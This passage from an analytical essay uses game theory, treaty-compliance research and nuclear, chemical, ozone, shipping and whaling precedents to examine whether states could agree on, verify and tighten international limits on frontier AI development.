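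Restraint can be the better option if the states face this choice again and again. Suppose each values the next round at 80% of the present one, and both will race permanently once either notices that the other has cheated. Permanent restraint is then worth 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 and so on, which adds up to 15. If A cheats and B notices after one round, A gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. With the same discounting, that adds up to 9, so A does better by not cheating.

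The result depends on how much each side values the future. If A values the next round at only 40% of the present one, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. A government might discount the future this heavily if it expected to lose power soon or thought its rival was about to leave the agreement.

Whether A should cheat also depends on how soon B notices. At 80%, cheating that stays hidden for three rounds is worth 14.8, slightly less than restraint. If it stays hidden for four rounds, or a year, it is worth 16.8, and A should cheat.

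The value of winning matters even more. Suppose B notices cheating after one round, but A has some chance of gaining a decisive lead before then. If such a lead is worth 25, the same as getting 5 in every round forever, A should cheat only if its chance of success is above about 38%. If the lead is worth 100, a chance of 7% is enough. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models an AI agreement between two blocs, stability also depends on how much the first side to defect raises its chance of winning the race. Negotiators could therefore make an agreement more stable by slowing changes in the two sides' capabilities after a breach, even if they could not make a breach impossible.

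A known end date threatens cooperation. If both states were certain that the race would end in two years, neither would have a reason to restrain itself in the last round. Each would foresee this and race in the round before, and so on back to the present. A forecast that one laboratory will soon win the race could therefore undermine an agreement if both governments believed it, even if it was wrong. Keohane notes, however, that even a little uncertainty about the other player can make cooperation rational again.

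Penalties can help when the prospect of future rounds is not enough to secure restraint. If a state lost 3 points a round for breaking the agreement, for instance because others stopped selling it chips, racing alone would bring it 2 points instead of 5, which is less than it would get from restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if violating an agreement is worse for a state than complying, the agreement gives states that care about safety a competitive advantage.

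### When many states have to agree

The economist Scott Barrett studied the same problem for larger groups in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple example shows why wide participation is hard to achieve. Suppose there are 100 states, and each state that restrains itself loses 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4. If only two states restrain themselves, each gains 8 and loses 10, so they would rather not. If three do, each gains 12 and comes out 2 ahead. All three stay, because if one left, the other two would stop. A fourth state would lose 10 by joining and gain only 4 more, so it prefers to stay out and receive the 12 without restraining itself. The treaty therefore has three members, although each state would be 390 ahead if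 all 100 took part.

If each state's restraint gave every state a benefit of only 0.15, the treaty would need 67 members before joining was worthwhile. It would look far more successful, but each state's net gain would be only 5 even if all 100 joined. Barrett likewise found that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when they offer little gain.

The problem is currently smaller for frontier AI because so few states build it. In the running example, A and B carry out all frontier development, so an agreement between them would cover the whole risk. The problem would grow as more states became able to train such models, since each newcomer could benefit from the others' restraint. Barrett's work also suggests making it less attractive to stay out, as the Montreal Protocol's parties did by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members.

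Fear of a catastrophe can make cooperation easier, but only if states know where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups play a game for money, much of which they lost if the group contributed too little. Groups usually cooperated when they knew how much they had to contribute to avoid the loss, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they did not know the required amount, cooperation collapsed. A laboratory game is limited evidence about governments. But nobody knows at what capability frontier AI would become catastrophic, so AI resembles the version of the game in which the required amount was unknown.

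### Compliance with treaties that require little

Supporters often point out that most states obey most treaties most of the time. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance then shows that the treaty was easy to obey. When a treaty requires states to make large changes, they are more tempted to cheat, and the members need stronger penalties to prevent it.

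This is a serious objection to the Chayeses' preference for persuasion. If states set a global risk limit at a level that American and Chinese laboratories already met, both countries would probably comply, and the world would be about as dangerous as before. Complying with a limit that made A cut its risk from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000 would be much harder, and states' compliance with easier treaties would be poor evidence that A would do it.

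Demanding treaties can succeed despite this objection. The Montreal Protocol was demanding, and nearly all countries complied with it. But its parties relied on trade restrictions and a fund, which fits the view that difficult agreements need more than persuasion. Easy agreements can still be useful if states tighten them later, as they did with the Protocol.

### A state that believes it is winning

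While explaining in September 2026 why he did not want to "integrate" with China on AI, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to The Irish Times. A few days later, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, KSL reported in *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump's reasoning makes sense if the lead is large. Suppose A is so far ahead that it gets 4 a round instead of 1 when both states race. Mutual restraint gives it only 3, so A would refuse the deal even if it could check B's compliance perfectly. Earlier that month Trump had also said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). If he is right about the value of winning, even a small chance of a decisive lead is a reason to race.

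The state that is behind on these same numbers has a reason to ask for cooperation. In July, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He may well mean it, but China would have reason to say so even if it did not intend to accept a limit.

If A's lead were smaller and it expected only 2 a round from a continued race, mutual restraint at 3 would be the better deal. A leader that expects to lose its advantage should bargain while it still has something to offer. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and tested its own bomb three years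 later. So even when a leader offers to accept limits, its rival may not trust the offer.

A treaty's terms could matter as much as the size of the lead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers could train models above a set amount of computation if they accepted strict oversight. They would have to pause only if auditors found the risk unacceptable. A government that believed its laboratories were safe would expect to lose little by joining. However, an international network of safety institutes would have the power to order a pause, and Rabkin objects to this kind of delegation.

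A leader also has reason to reconsider if its own systems endanger it. Suppose each state that races causes accidents that lower both states' payoffs by the same number of points. A's payoffs then change as follows.

| Cost to each state, per racing state | Both restrain | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −4 |

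When the cost is 2.5, A does better by restraining itself whether or not B does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

When the cost is 1.5, A still wants to race if B restrains itself, but not if B races. Each state then wants to be the first to commit to racing, so that the other gives way. The threat that supported the repeated agreement also weakens, because A would harm itself by racing to punish B. A would need another penalty, such as cutting off trade in chips. A moderate danger can therefore make an agreement less stable than a small or very large danger would.

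Much of the disagreement between Trump and the supporters of a limit is therefore about facts. He said in September that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating hypothetical risks, which puts him near the first row. Someone who thought the true cost was closer to that in the third row would want the United States to slow down even if it were certain to stay ahead.

A serious accident could move a government from one row to another. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed the ban on atmospheric tests. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for warnings but not on limits on what their laboratories may build.

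## Whether rivals' compliance can be checked at a price states accept

A government that would gain from mutual restraint may still refuse it because it expects its rival to cheat. Suppose A and B each promise to keep their yearly risk to 1 in 20,000. A slows its laboratories to comply, but B secretly runs a risk of 1 in 1,000. The world's total risk is then 10.5 in 10,000, more than ten times the combined limit of 1 in 10,000, and A has given up part of its lead for nothing.

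Inspectors might catch B breaking the limit, but A would have to let them into its own laboratories too. The most valuable thing there is the trained model, a set of files that would fit on a few disks. If an inspector copied those files for B, B would quickly have what A had spent billions of dollars on. But without inspection the limit binds only honest states, and this dilemma is behind the objection from distrust.

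Inspection methods that reveal cheating and little else could overcome this objection. Nuclear inspectors have looked for such methods for more than fifty years, and their record is the best evidence of what states will accept.

### What ordinary safeguards missed in Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections to check that they do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Before the 1990s, inspectors mostly visited sites that a state had declared and compared the material there with the state's records. They rarely looked for undeclared sites.

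Inspectors visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha regularly in the 1980s, measured carefully and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections left out because Iraq had chosen what the inspectors measured.

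### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards. It is meant to let inspectors give assurance about undeclared as well as declared activities, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024).

States that accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for uranium particles.

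The wider declarations have exposed at least one secret project. South Korea's protocol entered into force in February 2004, and that August the government disclosed that its scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. The amount was far too small for a bomb, but ordinary safeguards had missed the enrichment.

By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had the Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The total overstates how willing states are to open up valuable sites, because about 100 of the 191 have so little nuclear material that the agency applies reduced checks. Japan, Germany and Canada are better evidence, because all three accepted the protocol despite having large nuclear industries with commercial secrets. But they are American allies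 with no nuclear weapons programme to hide, so they have less to lose from inspection than a state in an arms race would.

Checking compliance with nuclear safeguards is a large but manageable operation. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks and had nearly 1,400 cameras installed, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

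### Why some states refuse

Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are not on the IAEA's 2024 list of states that have signed an additional protocol or had one approved (*Conclusion of Additional Protocols*).

Brazil is the clearest example of a state worried that inspections would expose its secrets. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende. It said that the design was a trade secret and that inspectors could measure the uranium going in and out without seeing the machines. After months of talks, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves but kept the centrifuges largely hidden. This outcome is encouraging for AI because it suggests that inspectors can sometimes check a quantity without learning how the equipment works.

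Brazil also refuses on principle. According to the Japanese website Hiroshima for Peace, it opposes making the protocol a standard part of safeguards because it does not want voluntary steps to turn into legal duties. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress towards disarmament.

Argentina points to the inspections it already shares with Brazil, once its nuclear rival. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Egypt will not accept further duties while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Better methods of protecting secrets would not address Egypt's objection, which is that a neighbour accepts no comparable limit.

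Saudi Arabia may get American nuclear technology without accepting the protocol. A planned agreement with the United States would let inspectors in with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Declared sites were also where inspectors looked in Iraq. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, nonetheless called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", as Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. American lawmakers have yet to approve the deal. Their approval would suggest that governments relax their inspection demands for friendly countries.

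These states can all refuse the protocol because it is optional. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a draft final text for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty called joining the protocol a "sovereign decision". A treaty on frontier AI could not leave its main checks optional, because the state that refused them might be A or B.

### Iran and the fear that inspections guide attacks

Iran signed the protocol in December 2003, a year after an exile group had revealed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. It applied the protocol voluntarily until early 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran applied the protocol again from January 2016, under a deal with six world powers that lifted many sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States from that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

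Inspectors had meanwhile found traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained the traces, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. By November, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, the agency's head told its board (IAEA, 2025), but Iran has kept them out of the bombed ones. A new war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026.

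Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much is left. On 13 November 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

That month Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would get no access to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. He suspected them of wanting to find out how well American weapons had worked (Khaleej Times, *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran also told IAEA members that it had no solid guarantee that inspection findings would not be used "for further attacks" (The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let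 inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

Iran's fear that inspections could help its enemies is reasonable, though it may be partly a pretext, since Iran has an obvious motive to hide its uranium. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A state with frontier laboratories would have similar worries, because a list of its data centres and their defences would help a rival bomb or sabotage them.

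The case also moved slowly. The agency had been investigating the uranium traces since 2018, and after its finding the board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and each can veto Council action. Such action is therefore unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Even good inspectors can only find a breach, and other states still have to respond.

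### Managed access and the American exclusion

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Additional Protocol, a state may ask for such limits to protect commercial information or knowledge that would help others build weapons. For example, the state might cover a machine or switch off a screen. Inspectors must still be able to establish that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity.

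The United States reserved a stronger right. Its protocol, in force since January 2009, excludes any inspection that would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance", and the American government decides which activities qualify. This does little harm to nuclear safeguards, since everyone knows the United States has nuclear weapons. But the United States would be one of the two states whose compliance mattered most in an agreement on frontier AI, and the same exclusion could close its military data centres to inspectors.

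China also has a protocol in force, but as a nuclear-weapon state it accepted much narrower duties than Japan or Germany did. The 144 acceptances are therefore weak evidence of what either of the leading AI-developing states would allow at home.

States' other treaties are better evidence of which inspections they will accept. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket plant in Utah for 13 years, while Americans watched a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The inspectors could check large vehicles leaving the site but could not move freely through the factory. The United States and China also accept routine inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

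That convention also allows more intrusive checks. In a challenge inspection, any member can demand that inspectors search any place in another member's territory. The accused state can limit what inspectors see, under rules for "managed access", but it can't refuse the inspection. The convention's executive council can stop the search only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the convention has been in force since 1997 and members have accused each other of cheating.

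A government might not request an inspection because finding nothing would embarrass it and seem to clear the accused state. It might also have to reveal its intelligence, and it could face a request for inspection in return. The unused right to request inspections may still deter some cheating, but nobody can tell how much. A powerful state might also refuse to cooperate. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention itself has no such exception.

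### What inspectors could check in AI

Frontier AI is easier to inspect than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore record the chips as they left the factories and track them afterwards. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national rules and a separate agreement under which only states that complied could import the best chips. This would give states a reason to accept inspection, though a weaker one for those that can make such chips themselves.

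*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the methods one government could use to check another's compliance. The table lists some of the main ones and how ready Scher and Thiergart judged each to be in November 2024.

| What inspectors check | Method | What the host reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, counting and cameras | The location and size of data centres | Possible immediately |
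| Where the chips are | Chips that report their own location | Perhaps only a general location | Needs chips that better resist tampering |
| That nobody is doing a large training run | Records of chip use, with inspectors repeating some of the work | Code and data, unless the work stays in a data centre that both sides trust | No such trusted centre yet, and hard to build |
| That nobody is doing a large training run | Slow data links between groups of chips, which suit everyday use but not training | The building and its wiring, but no code | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
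| That nobody is doing a large training run | A secure processor attached to each chip | Very little, if it works as intended | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| That test results come from the right model | Agreed tests inside a protected part of a chip | Little beyond the results | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a hostile state |

Most of the verification methods that will be ready soonest require physical access, while those that would best protect secrets need more research. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they were determined enough, because visits can often replace missing technology. That condition is hard to meet because governments that distrust each other are the least likely to allow visits.

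Interviews and whistleblower protections could help verify almost any agreement and would require no new equipment. The exile group that revealed Natanz shows what people with inside knowledge can contribute. But reporting a breach is riskier for employees in countries that punish leaks harshly, so a treaty that relied on them would probably expose breaches in open societies more often than in closed ones.

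### Why a probability is harder to check than computing power

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁷ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year, enough to break the limit. If inspectors confirm how it used 80% of that capacity, the remaining 20% is about 2.5 × 10²⁶, a quarter of what a forbidden run would need. They can conclude that the centre did not break the limit on its own. If a state has many such centres, inspectors have to confirm a larger share, since the unexplained remainders add up.

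Inspectors have nothing similar to count if the limit is a probability. If state A's laboratories kept to an agreed yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, they would have a 99.9% chance of going twenty years without a disaster. At 1 in 200, a hundred times the agreed risk, the chance would still be about 90%. State B could therefore learn almost nothing from twenty safe years about whether A had complied.

Instead, B would have to judge A's safety case, the structured argument that a laboratory's work is acceptably safe. This would require far more access than counting chips, because the risk depends on what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, who could steal it and whether the staff follow the rules. Even with full access, B's experts could estimate a much higher risk than A's did. Scher and Thiergart would ideally restrict AI through approved safety cases, but they used computing power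 as a proxy because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough.

Computing power is a proxy that is easier to check but less closely tied to the danger. If developers learned to do twice as much with the same computation every year, after three years a run of 10²⁶ operations could achieve what originally took 8 × 10²⁶. A state could then pass every inspection while the risk from its AI increased. Belfield acknowledges that controls on computing power would be much less attractive if methods became far more efficient.

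A capability threshold lies between the two. Inspectors could run agreed tests to see whether a model had a forbidden ability, without estimating the chance of a disaster. They would need some access to the model, and the tests are still immature. A treaty could select models for testing by how much computing power they used, so most data centres would only have to account for their chips.

### How fast detection accumulates

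A small yearly chance of discovery grows if the cheating continues. If inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering a secret programme each year, they have about a 66% chance of discovering it within three years (1 − 0.7³) and about an 83% chance within five.

That might be good enough for a programme that takes a decade, but a laboratory can train a model in months. The same inspectors would have only a 16% chance of detection within six months. To raise that chance to 66%, they would need a yearly detection rate of about 88%. The IAEA concentrates its inspections on a state's fastest routes to a bomb, and its shortest category covers routes that take two years or less. Nearly every route to a dangerous model could fall into that category.

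The repeated game from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much detection A and B would need. In that game, lasting restraint was worth 15 to A. If B has a 30% chance of discovering cheating each year, spread evenly over the year's four rounds, cheating is worth about 20 to A. Cheating would leave A worse off than restraint only if B's chance of discovering it were above 25% a round, or about 68% a year. A larger prize for winning the race would raise that threshold.

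Inspectors who look harder also raise more false alarms. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A cheats in a given year. B's monitoring catches 30% of cheating but also raises an alarm in 5% of the years when A complies. After an alarm, the chance that A has cheated is only 40%. If B responded by racing, it would be ending an agreement that A had kept 60% of the time. B would first need a quick way to investigate, such as a challenge inspection that states were willing to use.

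### A trial between rivals

Much of this dispute depends on how often inspectors would catch a forbidden training run and how much else they would learn while looking. Nobody has measured either, but rivals could do so before accepting a limit.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty for years because it doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Better relations between the two countries also helped.

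For AI, each government could set aside a data centre with no secret work in it. The host would run a mixture of permitted and forbidden training jobs, scaled down to save money, and visiting inspectors would try to identify the forbidden ones. If they caught all of 20 forbidden jobs, both sides could be 95% confident that the method caught at least 86% of such jobs under those conditions. The permitted jobs would show how often the inspectors raised false alarms. The host's security experts could then try to reconstruct secrets from everything the inspectors had recorded.

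Such a trial would not show whether inspectors could find an undeclared data centre. To test that, the two countries would need a second exercise in which they tried to account for every advanced chip from a few factories over a year or more. They could start with less sensitive work, since Bessent already expects them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

Good results in both exercises would greatly weaken the objection from distrust, at least for a limit on computing power. If the visitors missed many forbidden jobs or took home valuable secrets, A and B would have good reason to reject a strict limit until the methods improved. If A and B agreed in advance on acceptable rates of detection and leakage, it would be harder for either to dismiss the results later.

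## Whether a limit can be tightened without every state's consent

Suppose states A and B agree to limit the computation used to train a model, and each can check that the other complies. The limit could soon be too loose, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. It could also become needlessly strict if researchers found better ways to make models safe. In either case, the states would have to change it quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow almost 400-fold in the five years that ratifying a change might take.

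Ratification can also fail completely. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, explains in *Conventions* that amendments to its early treaties usually took effect only after two thirds of the members had accepted them. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they wrote a new convention instead.

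A faster procedure for tightening a limit has to do without some states' consent, so it involves the kind of delegation Rabkin objects to. Someone who cares about sovereignty may fear such a procedure more than a strict limit, because nobody can know in advance what later votes will require.

### Four ways to change rules without ratification

Governments have nonetheless accepted such procedures in several fields.

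| Field | Who adopts a change | What can still stop it | Usual time before it binds | How one state can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9)) | All parties, by consensus or, as a last resort, by two thirds of votes, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | Nothing | Six months after formal notice | Only by leaving the treaty |
| Safety at sea (1974 convention) | Two thirds of the parties voting | Objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage | 18 to 24 months | By objecting in time |
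| Aviation (Chicago Convention, Articles 38 and 90) | Two thirds of an elected council | Disapproval by a majority of all members | Three months or more | By giving notice that its rules differ |
| Whaling (1946 convention) | Three quarters of votes | Nothing | 90 days, or longer if a state objects | By objecting in time |

The ozone procedure is the hardest for a state to escape. The current text of UNEP's *Article 2* lets the parties speed up cuts in chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already controls, on the basis of regular scientific assessments. The changes they adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 included a lower ceiling on developed countries' use of HCFCs, which had replaced some CFCs. Most of the changes took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

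States may tolerate this power because it is narrow. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted an amendment adding HFCs in 2016, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. The parties have also apparently never voted on an adjustment, because they have always reached consensus. So the Protocol is good evidence that states will agree to such a power, but much weaker evidence that they would obey after losing a vote.

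In shipping, governments use tacit acceptance, under which a change binds states unless enough of them object in time. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted rules requiring ships and ports to have security plans. The rules were adopted in December 2002 and took effect in July 2004. A state that objects to a change is not bound by it, as happened when the United States rejected the 2024 changes to international health regulations. But a shipping state gains little by objecting, because its ships still need foreign ports, where officials may insist on the new rules.

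Aviation gives states more freedom to depart from international standards. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) of how its own rules differ. In November 2006 ICAO raised the age limit for captains on international flights from 60 to 65, provided the co-pilot was under 60. The United States kept a limit of 60 for its own airlines for another year. Other countries may refuse to recognise licences that fall below the standards. Over the high seas, however, ICAO's rules apply without national variations. This is the closest parallel to catastrophic AI risk, because a state that departed from the rules there would endanger other countries' aircraft.

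Objections have allowed a state to ignore the International Whaling Commission's most important decision, its 1982 vote of 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru later withdrew its objection, as did Japan after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Norway is now one of the two countries behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, so even governments that favour international control may want to be able to opt out of particular decisions.

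An opt-out from a stricter AI limit might do less harm than expected. Suppose states vote to halve A's and B's shares of the tolerated risk from 1 in 20,000 each to 1 in 40,000 each, but A objects and keeps its old share. The total risk still falls from 1 in 10,000 to 0.75 in 10,000, which is half the reduction the others wanted. B might then object too, which would leave the total where it was before the vote. This holds only for a limit on the risk itself, because an old computation threshold would allow more risk every year as methods improved.

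### The dispute over net-zero rules for shipping

Tacit acceptance begins only after governments have adopted a change, so opponents can try to prevent adoption, as they have with the IMO's Net-Zero Framework. The framework would combine increasingly strict emission standards for ships' fuel with a price on greenhouse gases. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tons, which account for over 85% of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

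Governments approved the draft IMO Net-Zero Framework in April 2025 and met that October to adopt it. The United States led a group seeking a delay and threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Delegates then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Adoption would have required two thirds of the votes, but a simple majority was enough to postpone it.

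In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other oil producers also opposed it. Even so, a spring meeting left the framework unchanged and another round in September left it largely intact, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. Observers of the September talks thought at least two thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and rewarding early adopters, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026).

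This support did not lead to a vote. A working group in late November ended without an agreed text, and several delegations argued that mandatory payments fell outside the treaty annex that the framework would amend. On 30 November IMO extended its regular committee meeting into 4 December, the day it had reserved for adoption, so governments cannot adopt the framework before 2027 (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). By 3 December delegates were preparing to renegotiate the emission targets, and observers expected the rules to start in 2029 instead of 2027 (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). The committee had not yet approved that outcome.

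This dispute offers some comfort to people who worry about sovereignty, because the United States helped delay a rule that most governments apparently wanted, even though it registers only a small share of the world's merchant tonnage. It is less comforting for smaller states, because if the American threats changed votes, they interfered with those governments' own choices. But threats may not fully explain the delay. According to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*, wars have disrupted oil supplies since April 2025 and made governments more anxious about energy. The article also says the United States firmly opposes charges that could raise billions of dollars for an IMO fund. It might oppose an AI limit without such payments less strongly, though Kratsios's speeches suggest otherwise.

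The delay alone would be a serious problem for AI, because at the rate Emberson gives, the world's AI computing power would have grown about sevenfold between April 2025 and December 2026.

### Who could block a change to an AI limit

A treaty on frontier AI could copy the blocking rule from the 1974 convention and replace tonnage with computing power. If all 193 UN members joined, any 65 of them could block a change, even if they had no chips. Any state or group of states with at least half of the world's AI computing power could also block it.

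The United States would have a veto by itself. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Chinese-language news report on the estimates. The American share of AI data centres' power capacity was similar, at 67% in 2024, and will be about 73% in 2030, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026).

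China would have no veto on any of the available measures, but its share varies a good deal:

- about 18% of AI chips by number, as 何 reports;
- 15% of the performance of large computing clusters in May 2025, by Epoch AI's count;
- about 10% of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models;
- just over 5% if one counts only chips that Chinese companies own, as Epoch AI did for the end of 2025.

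Some of these figures are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Chinese companies may also use smuggled chips, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that these made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Correcting the figures is unlikely to bring China's share close to half.

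China would have little reason to accept a rule that let the United States but not China block changes. Drafters could raise the blocking share to 80%, so that the United States would need a partner with at least 8%, such as China. Or they could lower it to 10%, which would give China a veto too if the treaty counted computing power by location, but not if it counted chips by owner. Shipping has a similar problem, because Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage, mostly for foreign owners.

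Votes weighted by computing power would also reward states for building more of it, a poor incentive in a treaty meant to slow AI development. The Montreal Protocol began with this flaw. Under its original wording, a two-thirds vote on an adjustment counted only if the states in favor accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the harmful chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace that condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developed and developing countries.

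A frontier AI treaty could follow the ozone rule by requiring separate majorities of developer states and other states. With only two developer states, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto. With five, three could outvote the other two. The rule would therefore protect individual developer states now, but less so as more countries learned to build frontier models.

Limiting what the fast procedure can change could also reassure parliaments. They could ratify the tolerable risk level, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, and let a committee adjust only the computation threshold that serves as its proxy. If developers needed half as much computation each year to achieve the same result, the treaty could halve the threshold automatically each year unless two thirds of the members voted otherwise, and require ratification for any larger cut. Voters would then have approved both the aim and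 the fastest rate of tightening, though the experts who measured progress in methods would still have considerable influence. Affected states have more to fear from a looser limit, so they could ask for a larger majority to raise the threshold.

### Article X and North Korea's withdrawal

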